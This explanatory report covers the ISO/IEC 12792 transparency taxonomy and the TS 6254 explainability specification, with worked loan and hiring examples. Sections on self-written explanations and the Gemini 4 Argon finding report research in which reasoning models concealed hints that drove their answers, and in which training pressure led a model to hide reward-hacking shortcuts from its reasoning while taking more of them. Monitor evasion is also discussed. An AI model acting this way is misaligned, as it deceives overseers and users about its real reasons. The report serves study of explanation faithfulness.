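# ISO/IEC 12792 and ISO/IEC TS 6254: the international standards for AI transparency and explainability

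## How the two standards were drafted and their terms defined, up to 2025

ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, classifies the information that an organisation can disclose about an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as its intended purpose or the data behind it (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO/IEC TS 6254, whose title begins *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*, classifies methods for explaining why a system behaves as it does (ISO/IEC, 2025). A bank that uses AI to score loan applications could use 12792 to decide what to document about its scoring system, and TS 6254 to choose a way of explaining to an applicant, or to its own engineers, why an application failed.

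### The committee and the two types of document

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are associations of national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. The national bodies send experts to technical committees and vote on the drafts. The two organisations run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, which has an AI subcommittee, SC 42. JTC 1 proposed SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok, the management boards of ISO and IEC considered the proposal in November 2017, and the subcommittee first met in Beijing in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). That October, SC 42 set up Working Group 3, on trustworthiness, and both documents come from this group.

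ISO and IEC standards are voluntary and bind a company only where a contract or a law requires it to follow them. ISO/IEC 12792 is an International Standard, while ISO/IEC TS 6254 is a technical specification (TS), a lower-ranking document that ISO and IEC use when a subject is still developing or when there is not yet agreement for a full International Standard. In the German catalogue, DIN lists TS 6254 as a "pre-standard" and ISO/IEC 12792 as a current standard. The lower rank suits explainability, a field in which industry and academia are still "actively exploring emerging methods", according to the introduction to TS 6254.

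### From proposal to publication

The explainability project came first. At its October 2020 meeting, SC 42 agreed to ballot its members on starting it. *ISO/IEC CD TS 6254*, a tracking page from the AI Standards Hub, a British forum for AI standards work, lists 11 February 2021 as the project's first date, roughly when a twelve-week ballot would have closed. A committee draft, the first full text on which national bodies comment formally, followed in June 2023, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 15 August. The final draft is dated 3 March 2025. ISO/IEC published the specification on 5 September 2025, ten months after the due date in the project's record.

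The stated purpose of explainability changed during drafting. In the original proposal, which survives as BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 6254*, the overarching goal was to "improve" the trustworthiness of AI systems, and explanations would help users decide how much to "trust" a system. In the published introduction, the goal is to "evaluate" trustworthiness, and users decide how much to "rely on" the system. The newer wording is more careful, because a good explanation can reveal that a system deserves no trust at all without making it more trustworthy.

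SC 42 agreed to ballot the transparency project a year later, in October 2021, and AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC DIS 12792* gives 15 February 2022 as the project's first date. According to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 12792*, the proposers named Google's Model Cards, IBM's FactSheets and Microsoft's Transparency Notes, which are forms for describing a model or a service to outsiders, and thought that annexes to the standard could contain comparable forms for different readers. ISO/IEC registered the draft International Standard on 15 February 2024, and the national bodies voted on it from April to July 2024. During the public comment period, Serwano's *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792* presented the draft to British readers as a starting point for further discussion rather than a detailed analysis of transparency. ISO/IEC's final draft of 19 May 2025 went to a second vote from 2 June to 28 July, in parallel with a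 vote in the European standards body CEN. ISO/IEC 12792 was published on 11 November 2025, about four years after the decision to ballot it, compared with almost five years for the technical specification, which is a lighter type of document than a full International Standard.

Each project had an editor responsible for its text. In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the subcommittee reappointed Jaeho Lee of Korea as editor of TS 6254 and Rania Wazir of Austria as editor of 12792. Two experts who edited neither document did much to explain the drafts in public. Lauriane Aufrant contributed to TS 6254 as an expert of Working Group 3. She leads research on language processing for defence and security at the French institute Inria, according to StandICT.eu's *Lauriane Aufrant*. Adam Leon Smith of the United Kingdom edited other SC 42 documents, including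 a report on bias in AI systems, and convened a joint working group on the testing of AI.

### The London workshop of January 2023

Smith and Aufrant presented the early working drafts to an outside audience on 11 January 2023, at an afternoon workshop held by the AI Standards Hub at the Alan Turing Institute in London. AI Standards Hub's *Event review* counts 21 participants, from companies, government and regulators, civil society and universities. They spent most of the discussion on definitions and rewrote the ones in the drafts. The Hub posted the results for comment in AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability*, and they were then to go to Working Group 3. The table compares the proposed definitions with the 2025 wording.

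| Term | Workshop proposal, 2023 | Published text, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Availability to stakeholders of "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information" on relevant aspects of an AI system | The property of a system that appropriate information about it "is communicated to relevant stakeholders" (TS 6254) or "is made available" to them (12792) |
| Interpretability | How easily a stakeholder can comprehend, in good time, the system's objective, the reasons for its behaviour, whether it is working as it should, and how other inputs could change the outcome | No entry of its own in TS 6254, which treats the matter under explainability |
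| Explainability, with the label "policy" | Ability to give stakeholders "concise, accessible, sufficient and useful explanatory information" beyond the system's results | No counterpart |
| Explainability, with the label "algorithms" | Capability of a system "to correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior" in good time and open to scrutiny | The property by which a system "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" |

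Participants disagreed about the word "faithful" from the start. Some wanted "truthful", but the group settled on "faithful" as more appropriate. A commenter on the Hub's forum later argued that "truthful" demands more because it requires making the facts apparent, while information can be faithful if it represents something honestly, and suggested that the definition might need both words. Smith replied that he had switched to "truthful" for now, but the posted definition still has "faithful".

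Another commenter wanted a sharper line between interpretability and explainability. Under this proposal, a model is interpretable only if experts in the subject can predict its output fairly easily from a given input, while explainability means using a second, simpler algorithm to analyse the outputs of a model that nobody can understand. Smith promised to take the proposal to the working group but expected resistance. He thought that understanding an explanation was different from being able to anticipate a prediction. This seems right, since a doctor who is shown the shadow that made a diagnostic system flag a scan can understand the decision without having been able to predict it.

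The first of these commenters also objected to the labels, finding "policy" and "algorithms" too narrow, and noted that nobody had explained why transparency had no "policy" definition. Smith agreed to replace "algorithms" with "AI system" and to raise the "policy" label with ISO/IEC.

### Transparency and explainability as adopted

Both documents draw on ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's 2022 standard for AI vocabulary. ISO/IEC 12792 adopts all of that vocabulary and adds sixteen terms, many of them about conformity checks or environmental impact. Transparency is not one of the added terms because ISO/IEC 22989 already covers it. TS 6254 has thirty definitions. Four come from ISO/IEC 22989, five come from other standards, and the other twenty-one, including explainability, are given without a source. ISO charges for both documents, but its free preview of TS 6254 includes all thirty definitions as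 published, so this report does not rely on the March 2025 draft alone for any of them.

The definition of transparency keeps none of the workshop's five adjectives. It uses "appropriate" instead, which leaves much to the judgment of whoever decides what to disclose. It does not require the information to be faithful or truthful, though one can argue that false information is never appropriate. TS 6254 gives examples of what can count (performance, limitations, design choices, data sources) in one note to the entry, and warns in a second that disclosing the wrong things can breach security, privacy or confidentiality.

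The two documents also differ by a verb. In 22989, appropriate information is "made available" to stakeholders, and 12792 keeps this wording. SC 42 changed the verb to "communicated" in TS 6254. The final draft of March 2025 cited 22989 as the source without mentioning the change, but the published entry mentions it. The difference could matter in practice. A hospital supplier that posts a technical manual on its website has made information available, but it has hardly communicated anything to the patient whose scan the system reads. However, the drafters probably didn't mean to set two separate tests, since the introduction to 12792 has a third version, in which stakeholders "receive relevant information".

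In both wordings, transparency is a property of the system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), the identical European edition, states that an organisation can also be transparent, by communicating its activities and decisions. The taxonomy covers organisational transparency only so far as the organisation's principles and processes affect the AI system.

The definition of explainability changed more fundamentally. The workshop's "algorithms" definition required the machine to produce correct reasons for its own behaviour. The adopted definition requires that a particular human audience can understand those reasons, by whatever means, which is closer to what the workshop had called interpretability. It covers an engineer who learns why a model fails by plotting how its errors cluster, even if the system itself never offers an explanation. The adopted definition also drops the "policy"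 sense entirely. That sense had included documentation of the development process and basic training in algorithms for non-specialists, whereas the overview in TS 6254 expressly excludes transparency and AI literacy from explainability.

SC 42 chose "explainability" as an umbrella term so that the guidance would serve readers whatever label their regulations use. Researchers and lawmakers discuss much the same methods under the names explainability, interpretability and sometimes transparency. The drafters acknowledge that some circles call the whole subject interpretability and reserve "explainability" for something else, but they decline to draw that distinction. They do distinguish an *explanation*, which is the result of expressing reasons in a way that humans can understand, from an *interpretation*, which is the result of a human's understanding those reasons, with or without an explanation.

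"Interpretability" was a late addition to the title of ISO/IEC TS 6254. The 2020 proposal was for "objectives and methods for explainability", which had become "objectives and approaches for explainability" by the committee draft. The redlined draft of March 2025 shows "and interpretability" as an insertion. The addition helps readers who search for that word, but it came without a definition. The only related entry is for *intrinsic interpretability*, the property of a model whose structure or content holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form.

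The published terms include *simulatability*, which is close to the forum's idea that an expert should be able to predict the output. It is the ability of humans to take the information provided, apply the criteria in their heads and arrive at the output. It has its own entry, and a system does not need it to count as explainable.

### Two senses of "black box"

TS 6254 has separate terms for two largely unrelated reasons people call an AI system a black box. A *closed box* is a system or model from which a program can obtain only the outputs. An *opaque box* is one that lacks intrinsic interpretability. The March 2025 draft labels the first sense "access" and the second "explainability".

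A short decision tree that a company offers only through an online interface is a closed box, since outsiders can send it inputs and collect answers but cannot look inside. It is not opaque, because anyone who could see the tree could understand it. A large neural network whose developer has published every parameter online is opaque but not closed. According to a note to the definition, a structure of millions of parameters is not usually an intelligible way to represent a decision process. Someone who demands that a company "open the black box" therefore needs to know whether they mean a closed system or an opaque one, because publishing the parameters would give outsiders access without making an opaque system intelligible.

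### Rationale and justification

The overview in TS 6254 states that the reasons in the definition of explainability are "rationales or justifications". A *rationale* is the information, or the analysis of it, that the system actually based its decision on. A *justification* is information or analysis that would be sufficient for choosing the decision, whether or not it affected the system.

Suppose a bank's system refuses a woman a loan. In TS 6254's terms, approval and refusal are the possible *outcomes*, the refusal is the *decision*, and the *output* is the refusal plus anything else the system returns, such as a score. She owes 45% of her yearly income, and the bank's lending rules permit refusal above 40%. The bank writes to her that her debts are too high. This is a justification, because her debt is enough to support a refusal under the rules. But suppose the model gave her a low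 score because she had moved house three times in two years, and would have given her the same score if she had no debts. The moves are then the rationale, and if she pays off her debts because of the letter and applies again, the system will refuse her again.

The letter would still be an explanation under TS 6254, because expressing either a rationale or a justification is enough. (The two would have coincided here if the debt had driven the score.) ISO/IEC allows this deliberately. In the clause on stakeholders' objectives, it distinguishes developers, who need explanations that refer to the workings of the system, from end users, who need explanations they can understand and act on. For end users, an explanation can "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to those workings. This is reasonable, since a full account of a neural network would be no use to a loan applicant.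 But the letter points the woman in the example to her debt, which she can control but which makes no difference to her score.

The same document lists "ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons" among the aims of explainability. A justification alone cannot serve that aim, because it need not give the reasons the system used. Nor can *behavioural accuracy*, which concerns how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's decisions. If most applicants who owe more than 40% of their income also move often, the rule about debt will match most of the bank's refusals and score well, while naming the wrong cause for every one of them. The thirty definitions do not include faithfulness, the term researchers use for the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the output.

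## September 2025: TS 6254 and the methods for explaining AI systems

Many different things count as an explanation under TS 6254, and most of its sixty-odd pages help readers choose among them. Readers start with what a particular person wants to achieve (clause 6), then consider the stage of the system's life at which the need arises (clause 7), the properties the explanation should have (clause 8) and finally the method (clause 9). ISO/IEC charges 204 Swiss francs for the full text. The first five clauses and the start of the sixth are free to read. Only the headings of the rest are public, and they show what the document covers but not what it recommends.

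### From an objective to a method

Clause 6 covers ten kinds of stakeholder, including developers, auditors, regulators and the people affected by a system's decisions. In one of ISO/IEC's examples, a judge deciding whether to use an automated system that scores the risk of granting bail needs a global explanation, which describes how the model makes predictions in general. Later, when deciding how far to rely on the score in a particular case, the same judge needs a local explanation, which covers a single prediction. In another example, a doctor who is considering overruling a diagnosis because it is atypical needs to know what the system relied on. A doctor who has to tell a patient about a serious illness also needs an explanation the patient can follow.

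Clause 7 covers an AI system's life from inception to retirement. Its headings for design, testing and deployment separate work on the "explainability component" from explainability's contribution to each stage. Testers of the bail system would have to check whether its explanations are good, and could also use them to check the model. These two jobs are easy to confuse because an absurd explanation may mean that the model is relying on something absurd or that the explanation misrepresents a sensible model.

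In clause 8, the reader turns the need into a specification. According to ISO/IEC's table of contents, the properties to specify include the audience's expertise and the explanation's scope, completeness and depth. The table also lists six forms (numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based and interactive), and other headings cover technical constraints, such as how much access a method needs. The judge with a single case might specify a short text about one score, written for a reader who knows the law but not statistics. If the supplier keeps the model secret, the court can use only methods that work by sending in inputs and reading the outputs.

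### The four families of methods

Clause 9 sorts the methods themselves into four main families, with a page on explaining data at the end.

*Empirical analysis* means looking for patterns in a system's behaviour. The headings include error analysis, specially built datasets and ablation, which in research usually means removing part of a system to see what changes. A hospital might sort the scans its system misread and find that most came from one scanner.

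*Post hoc methods* analyse a model after its training. They take up about nine of the clause's twenty-four pages, more than any other family. The contrastive explanations method (CEM), which appears in the list of abbreviations, belongs here by the document's own definitions. It searches for the smallest set of factors whose presence supports a decision and the smallest set whose absence supports it. For a refused loan, these might be two missed payments and the lack of a savings account.

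*Inherently interpretable components* can be understood directly, without such a reconstruction. A loan officer can follow a short decision tree from the top to the refusal, and that path is how the system reached its decision. This makes these components attractive where reasons matter most, but it is hard to build a model of this kind that can analyze scans or carry on a conversation.

*Architecture- and task-driven methods* build the explanation into the way the system works. A diagnostic system could first list what it finds in an X-ray and then compute the diagnosis from that list alone, so that a doctor can check each step. This would fall under the heading "multi-step processing". Another heading is "rationale generation as auxiliary output". The most familiar example today is a language model that gives reasons alongside its answer.

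### The warnings in Annex C

Annex C, on "concerns and limitations", comes after all the methods and is about four pages long. It contains no requirements, but the overview in clause 5 makes the discussion of stakeholders' objectives subject to the annex. Its subheadings, which are public only in ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft, cover human cognitive biases, excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and how explanations reach people.

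The draft lists over-interpretation among the biases, alongside confirmation bias and misinterpretation. An applicant who reads that her address added four points to her risk score may conclude that moving would take four points off, but that does not follow, as the example below shows. Explanations can also be too persuasive, even when readers understand every word. A fluent explanation of a wrong diagnosis may lead a doctor to accept it when the diagnosis alone would have made her check again. The draft has a separate heading on how persuasion interacts with the reader's expertise. It classes information overload as a communication problem, which would arise, for example, if a loan applicant were given a list of forty weighted factors that few applicants could use.

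These concerns conflict. Cutting an explanation to three factors reduces the overload, but it also makes the model look simpler than it is, and so makes the explanation more persuasive.

### One score and two correct explanations

The choice of method can change an explanation considerably, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a risk score of f = 2a + 3b + 4ab, where a is 1 if the applicant has moved house often, b is 1 if she has missed a payment, and each is otherwise 0. The last term adds four points when both are true. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 3.

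| What is true of the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Frequent moves only (a) | 2 |
| Missed payment only (b) | 3 |
| Both | 9 |

One applicant has both and scores 9. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the 9 points between the two features. The method starts from the baseline of 0, adds the features one at a time in every order, and credits each with its average effect. If a comes first, it adds 2 and b then adds 7. If b comes first, it adds 3 and a then adds 6. So a gets (2 + 6)/2 = 4 and b gets (7 + 3)/2 = 5.

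A different method removes one feature at a time from the complete case. Without a, the score falls from 9 to 3, so a gets 6. Without b, it falls to 2, so b gets 7. These credits sum to 13, four more than the score, because removing either feature also removes the four points from the last term, so the method counts them twice. Shapley values split those four points equally between the two features.

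Both methods are local and post hoc because they explain a single prediction by analysing a finished model, and both results are correct. An auditor who wants to know how the nine points divide up needs the Shapley values. The applicant wants to know what would have happened without the missed payment, so she needs the figure of 7. Her score would have been 2, and the bank would have approved the loan. If she used the Shapley value of 5, she would wrongly expect a score of 4 and another refusal.

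The Shapley values also depend on the baseline. Suppose the bank compares her with a typical applicant who has also missed a payment. The baseline score is then 3, so a's Shapley value is all six remaining points and b's is zero.

TS 6254 defines a cause broadly enough to include the interaction of one factor with others, so the term 4ab is a cause in its own right. A list with one number per feature has no separate entry for it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of methods that produce such lists, compares them on nine formal properties, such as completeness, which requires the credits to add up. It also points out that there is no true attribution to measure the methods against, and that debugging, user trust and regulatory compliance call for different criteria. This supports the order of the clauses in TS 6254, because the bank cannot tell which set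 of numbers to send until it knows who is asking and why.

### Testing feature attributions

Researchers can still test whether an attribution depends on the model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and checked how the saliency maps changed. These maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. Some hardly changed, so they could not have explained what the model had learned. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods often identify different features as most important, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between the methods.

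*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured how often SHAP and LIME, two of the best-known explanation methods, fail. SHAP is based on Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple model around one prediction. Metamorphic testing checks software without knowing the right output, by testing whether results relate to each other as they should. A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict about equally well but may work differently inside. On the faithfulness test, SHAP and LIME each had a violation rate of 6% for models of Californian house prices. For models of wine quality, the rates were 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME.

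A second measure, a rank correlation that is about zero for random attributions, was 0.63 on the house data and 0.29 on the wine data for SHAP, and 0.71 and 0.31 for LIME. The attributions therefore carry information about the model in both cases, but much less on the wine data. The paper links the lower scores to correlations among the eleven chemical measurements in that data. Loan data tends to have the same problem, because income, debt and address are usually correlated. A good result for SHAP on one system is weak evidence that it will do well on another, so a bank would have to run the test on its own model.

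### Explanations that a model writes itself

Many people now get explanations from language models, which write them in ordinary sentences. Reasoning models also write a long chain of thought before they answer. This text may give the model's rationale or only a justification. Because the two can look identical, researchers deliberately introduce something that influences the answer and check whether the text mentions it.

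In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. He added six kinds of hint to the questions, such as an answer that the user seems to favour, or information in the metadata. Over 41,832 runs, he found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. An earlier study that Young cites used the same kinds of hint and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. All of these models are now well behind the best, so the figures are better evidence of how widely disclosure varies than of its current level.

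By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. Young's inference that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement may be too strong, because an answer to a multiple-choice question is short and leaves out most of the reasoning before it. Either way, someone who sees only the answer doesn't get the rationale. Brevity is a less plausible explanation for cases that *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts from earlier research, in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question, although its answer demonstrably depended on one.

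The percentages are uncertain. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints about the user's opinion, agreement between classifiers fell as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If researchers' methods disagree on whether a text discloses an influence, a company that wants to certify its own explanations will also find this difficult to determine.

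However, an overseer may not need the reasoning to disclose everything that influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes whether the reasoning is faithful from whether a monitor can use it to catch a problem. In one of its tests, a second model reads the reasoning and judges whether a hint influenced the answer, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. Signs include unusually thin reasoning and an elaborate case for an unlikely answer. In effect, the monitor looks for a justification given in place of the rationale. But it also receives the correct answer, which a doctor or a loan officer would not have.

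A model's written reasoning is more likely to show how it reached an answer when the model needs the writing to get there. A model can follow a simple hint silently and write an argument for the answer afterwards, but if it has to work something out to use the hint, some of that work should appear in the text. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that this holds across eleven models. Its experiments used only simple hints because some of the models could not manage complex ones, and the result would fail for a model that could hide its working in innocent-looking text.

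### The Gemini 4 Argon finding

Training can also turn rationales into justifications. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. A shortcut here means getting the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

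The model mentioned shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. If the shortcuts themselves increased at the same rate as those signs, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention shortcuts less, although the run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

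Presumably the pressure penalised writing down the real reason, so the text moved towards reasons that were not penalised. A company could do the same to its explanations by training a model on customers' ratings of them. Customers can judge whether a reason is clear and acceptable, but they cannot see whether the system used it. The training would therefore reward good justifications, and the explanations would keep the system's rationale only where customers happened to like it. A developer who uses the latitude in TS 6254 to optimise for comprehension alone can expect this result.

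### Looking inside the network

Researchers can avoid relying on unreliable self-reports by studying a network's internal computations directly, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first network's activity into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a city or a tone of voice. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a feature to see whether the output changes, a technique called steering.

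*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used steering to check whether SHAP correctly identifies which of these internal features matter. Across 116 features, the importance SHAP assigned to a feature correlated only modestly with the effect of steering it, at 0.26 in a linear set-up and 0.28 with a small neural network. SHAP's correlation with the direction of the effect, meaning whether a feature pushes the output up or down, was indistinguishable from zero in both. The model's plain weights did better on direction in the linear set-up, with a correlation of 0.41. So applying a standard post hoc method to the inside of a network does not make it reliable, and anyone who does this still needs to check the results by intervening.

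It is unclear how much of this research TS 6254 covers. Its definitions could include it, since a post hoc explanation can rest on any analysis of a finished model, and a cause can be the presence or absence of a step in the decision process. Clause 6 also says that developers benefit from explanations of a system's inner workings. But neither the headings nor the list of abbreviations mentions mechanistic interpretability or sparse autoencoders. In TS 6254, a "feature-based explanation" refers to input features, such as an applicant's income, while a sparse autoencoder's features lie inside the network. The research also requires access to the model's internals, so a court or customer without that access could not use it.

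### A list that ISO/IEC can revise

One reply to these criticisms is that a technical specification is guidance in a field that is still changing. ISO/IEC calls the taxonomy and the list of approaches "non-exhaustive", and the foreword refers to procedures for maintaining the document. The committee draft dates from June 2023, before reasoning models were on the market, so it would be unfair to expect the specification to cover them fully. Including a method in the catalogue also does not mean that ISO/IEC vouches for its faithfulness in every system.

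This is a good answer to complaints about missing methods, since a later edition can add them. It is less convincing on faithfulness, because the definitions permit explanation by justification and a longer clause 9 would not change that. The introduction also describes the listed methods as approaches that stakeholders "can use to comply with regulatory requirements", which may encourage a company to pick one and assume that is enough. The wine and Gemini results suggest that the company would have to test the method on its own system first, and again after further training. A revision could still allow justifications for end users but ask providers to label them as justifications, and to supply evidence of faithfulness whenever they present an explanation as the system's actual reason.

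## November 2025: ISO/IEC 12792 and the information to disclose about an AI system

ISO/IEC 12792 covers information such as what data an AI system learned from and which uses it is unfit for, which a bank can leave out even when it explains a refusal faithfully. In its introduction, ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) gives three objectives: to establish consistent terms, so that suppliers, customers, regulators and the public can communicate better and hold each other to account; to inform them which elements of transparency matter for which uses and audiences; and to provide a basis for standards on particular technologies, industries or regions.

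### A vocabulary for disclosure

The standard defines a taxonomy as a systematic classification of items into groups. Its own taxonomy classifies *information elements*, the kinds of fact that someone could disclose about a system. The standard describes what each element means and how it bears on the objectives of different stakeholders. Without shared definitions, two suppliers may both publish a list of "limitations", where one means tasks that its software does badly and the other means uses that its contract forbids. The taxonomy has separate elements for these, *functional limitations* and *precluded uses*, so a buyer can compare the same kind of information from each supplier.

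ISO/IEC charges 181 Swiss francs for the 45-page document. The first few pages, up to the start of clause 5.4, are free to read, and so are all the later headings. The headings name the elements, but most of the descriptions are in the paid text.

The free part of the standard does not require an organisation to disclose anything. All four parts of the taxonomy "can be considered" for a given system, and the elements are useful to consider "in at least some cases". *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, explains that in ISO/IEC standards "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" only a possibility. Even a "shall" in a voluntary standard binds only those who claim to conform to it, and their claim is valid only if they meet the requirement.

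A supplier's claim to conform to 12792 can therefore reasonably mean that the supplier considered the elements and used the terms as defined, but it is not evidence that the supplier disclosed any particular fact. Any requirements in the paywalled clauses would still have to fit with clause 5.3, which accepts that some elements will not suit a given case.

A buyer who wants more can write it into a contract, for example by requiring the supplier to provide the functional limitations and the data provenance. This would be a *specified requirement*, which the standard defines as a "need or expectation that is stated". An auditor could then check whether the supplier had met it.

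### The four levels

The elements fall into four levels, with a clause for each. The *context level* (clause 7) covers society and the environment. Labour practices and consumer needs have their own headings under society. For the environment, the standard defines several measures, including carbon footprint, water footprint and power usage effectiveness. Power usage effectiveness is the total energy a data centre consumes divided by the energy its computing equipment consumes. A centre that draws 12 gigawatt-hours in a year, 10 of which reach the computers, has a ratio of 1.2. Because the ratio measures overhead such as cooling, a company can report a low ratio even if its total consumption doubles.

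At the *system level* (clause 8), an organisation describes the product as a whole. The standard's table of contents starts with basic information and organisational processes, such as risk management, followed by the system's intended purposes, capabilities, functional limitations, and recommended and precluded uses. The technical elements include expected inputs and outputs, logging and storing, and human factors. A separate element, access to internal elements, covers, for example, whether outsiders can see the source code. The last elements cover quality and performance, including comparison with alternative systems.

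The *model level* (clause 9) covers the models within the system. Its elements include how a model is built, the data used, the computing hardware, the computational costs and any dependence on other models. Another is whether the model's purpose is consistent with the intended purposes of the system around it, which is worth checking when a supplier has reused a model built for a different job.

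The *dataset level* (clause 10) covers provenance, properties, biases and limitations, preparation and maintenance, and societal considerations. Provenance can include who funded a dataset, and preparation can include how much its labellers earned.

Datasets have their own level because organisations can reuse them unchanged in systems with different purposes. If five developers train diagnostic systems on the same collection of medical images, its owner can describe it once and each developer can refer to that description. This saves work and lets the owner correct mistakes in one place. But a general description may leave out details that matter for a particular use, so each developer still has to judge whether the data suits its system.

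### A system that ranks job applicants

Suppose a supplier sells software that scores applications for store-manager jobs from 0 to 100, and a retail chain uses the scores to decide which applications its recruiters read first. The table gives invented values for two elements at each level. The last column is a judgment about this example, not part of the standard.

| Level | Element | Invented value | Most useful to |
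|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices | The chain agreed the use of the software with its staff representatives | Auditor |
| Context | Environmental disclosures | 2 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per application | Employer |
| System | Functional limitations | The software cannot read scanned documents and scores them 0 | Applicant, employer |
| System | Precluded uses | Rejecting anyone whose application no recruiter has read | Applicant, employer, auditor |
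| Model | Dependence on other models | A general-purpose language model turns each CV into a list of skills | Employer, auditor |
| Model | Data used | 60,000 past applications, from which the scoring model learned to predict hiring | Auditor |
| Dataset | Data properties | 36,000 applications came from men and 24,000 from women | Auditor |
| Dataset | Data biases and limitations | Employers hired 2,250 of the men and 750 of the women | Auditor |

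The applicant benefits most from knowing about the limitation on scans, because she can upload a text file instead. The precluded use gives her grounds for complaint if the chain rejects her application unread. The chain needs to consider both facts together before it buys the system, because a scanned application scores 0 and drops to the bottom of the pile. If recruiters stop reading before they reach it, the chain has unintentionally put the system to the precluded use.

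The auditor also has to combine elements. Women make up a quarter of the people hired, and the dataset's properties show that this is not only because fewer women applied. Employers hired 2,250 of 36,000 men, or 6.25%, and 750 of 24,000 women, or about 3.1%. Software that learned to predict hiring from this record could easily reproduce the gap, so the auditor would next request the system's performance on men and women separately.

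None of this would inform the applicant why she scored 41. For that she needs an explanation of the kind that TS 6254 covers.

The supplier in the example did not build the language model that reads the CVs, and ISO/IEC 12792 describes how to document a product that uses another developer's model. The supplier writes its own system-level documentation, refers to the developer's model-level documentation for the language model, and adds a model-level section for its own scoring model. It can leave out any of the developer's precluded uses that concern other applications, such as a warning against using the language model for medical advice. A warning against using it to assess job applicants is clearly relevant, but the supplier would have a commercial reason to overlook it.

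If the software also learns from which applications the recruiters open, it is an *evolutive system*, one "whose behaviour can change without an explicit action from its AI developer". ISO/IEC's examples are systems that have a storage component, make use of users' actions and feedback, or learn continuously. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations would probably count, even if nobody retrains its model, but a system that changes only when its developer installs a new version would not.

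An evolutive system's documentation can become outdated as the system changes. The supplier might measure its accuracy in January, and by June the recruiters' habits would have changed the ranking. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that documents containing post-release information clearly show when they were last updated. For an evolutive system, readers seem to need at least a date on every performance figure. Even a system that never changes can perform worse as the world changes, for example when job titles change and old CVs stop being a good guide to new ones. The introduction to 12792 mentions this problem, called drift, but leaves detailed analysis of such effects to other standards.

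### From the 2024 draft to the published text

The draft that national bodies voted on, ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024), already had the four levels and nearly all of the elements. Its main gap was in the material before them. Its scope included relating the elements to stakeholders' objectives, but clause 6 went straight from a general introduction to a selection of stakeholder roles. The published standard adds a part on transparency objectives and goals to clause 6, a clause 5.3 on constraints on disclosure, and a definition of "data breach". Both new clauses were already in ISO/IEC's final draft of May 2025.

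SC 42 also replaced both annexes. Annex A now gives examples of transparency templates instead of examples of AI system transparency. Annex B now gives examples of stakeholder roles instead of covering disclosures for language data. Those disclosures appear to have moved to the dataset clause, which now has headings for language data and vision data.

The new Annex A is one page long, which leaves little room for the separate forms that the proposers had suggested for different readers. A company that wants a form for job applicants will probably have to design its own.

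### Reasons to withhold

Not every element in clauses 7 to 10 applies to every system. Sometimes there is nothing to disclose. For example, a supplier cannot compare a new type of system with alternatives if there are none. Other elements may be inappropriate. ISO/IEC gives the example of applying the usual diversity considerations to a dataset built to represent elderly women with a speech disorder.

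Disclosure is harder to decide when the information exists and somebody wants it. Clause 5.3 allows for companies keeping proprietary source code secret, contracts that prevent them from naming a dataset's funders, and the possibility that publishing data labellers' pay could invade their privacy. An organisation can also weigh the costs and benefits of disclosing each element, including harm to individuals and society.

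Amironesei and Dunietz describe the same conflict from the perspective of the people who write the documents. Test results that help a customer decide whether a model is suitable can also help an attacker. Details of the training data can expose the people in it or let competitors work out what a company is developing. Even if the company publishes nothing, staff who bring scattered records together to compile the documents may be able to re-identify people without authorisation.

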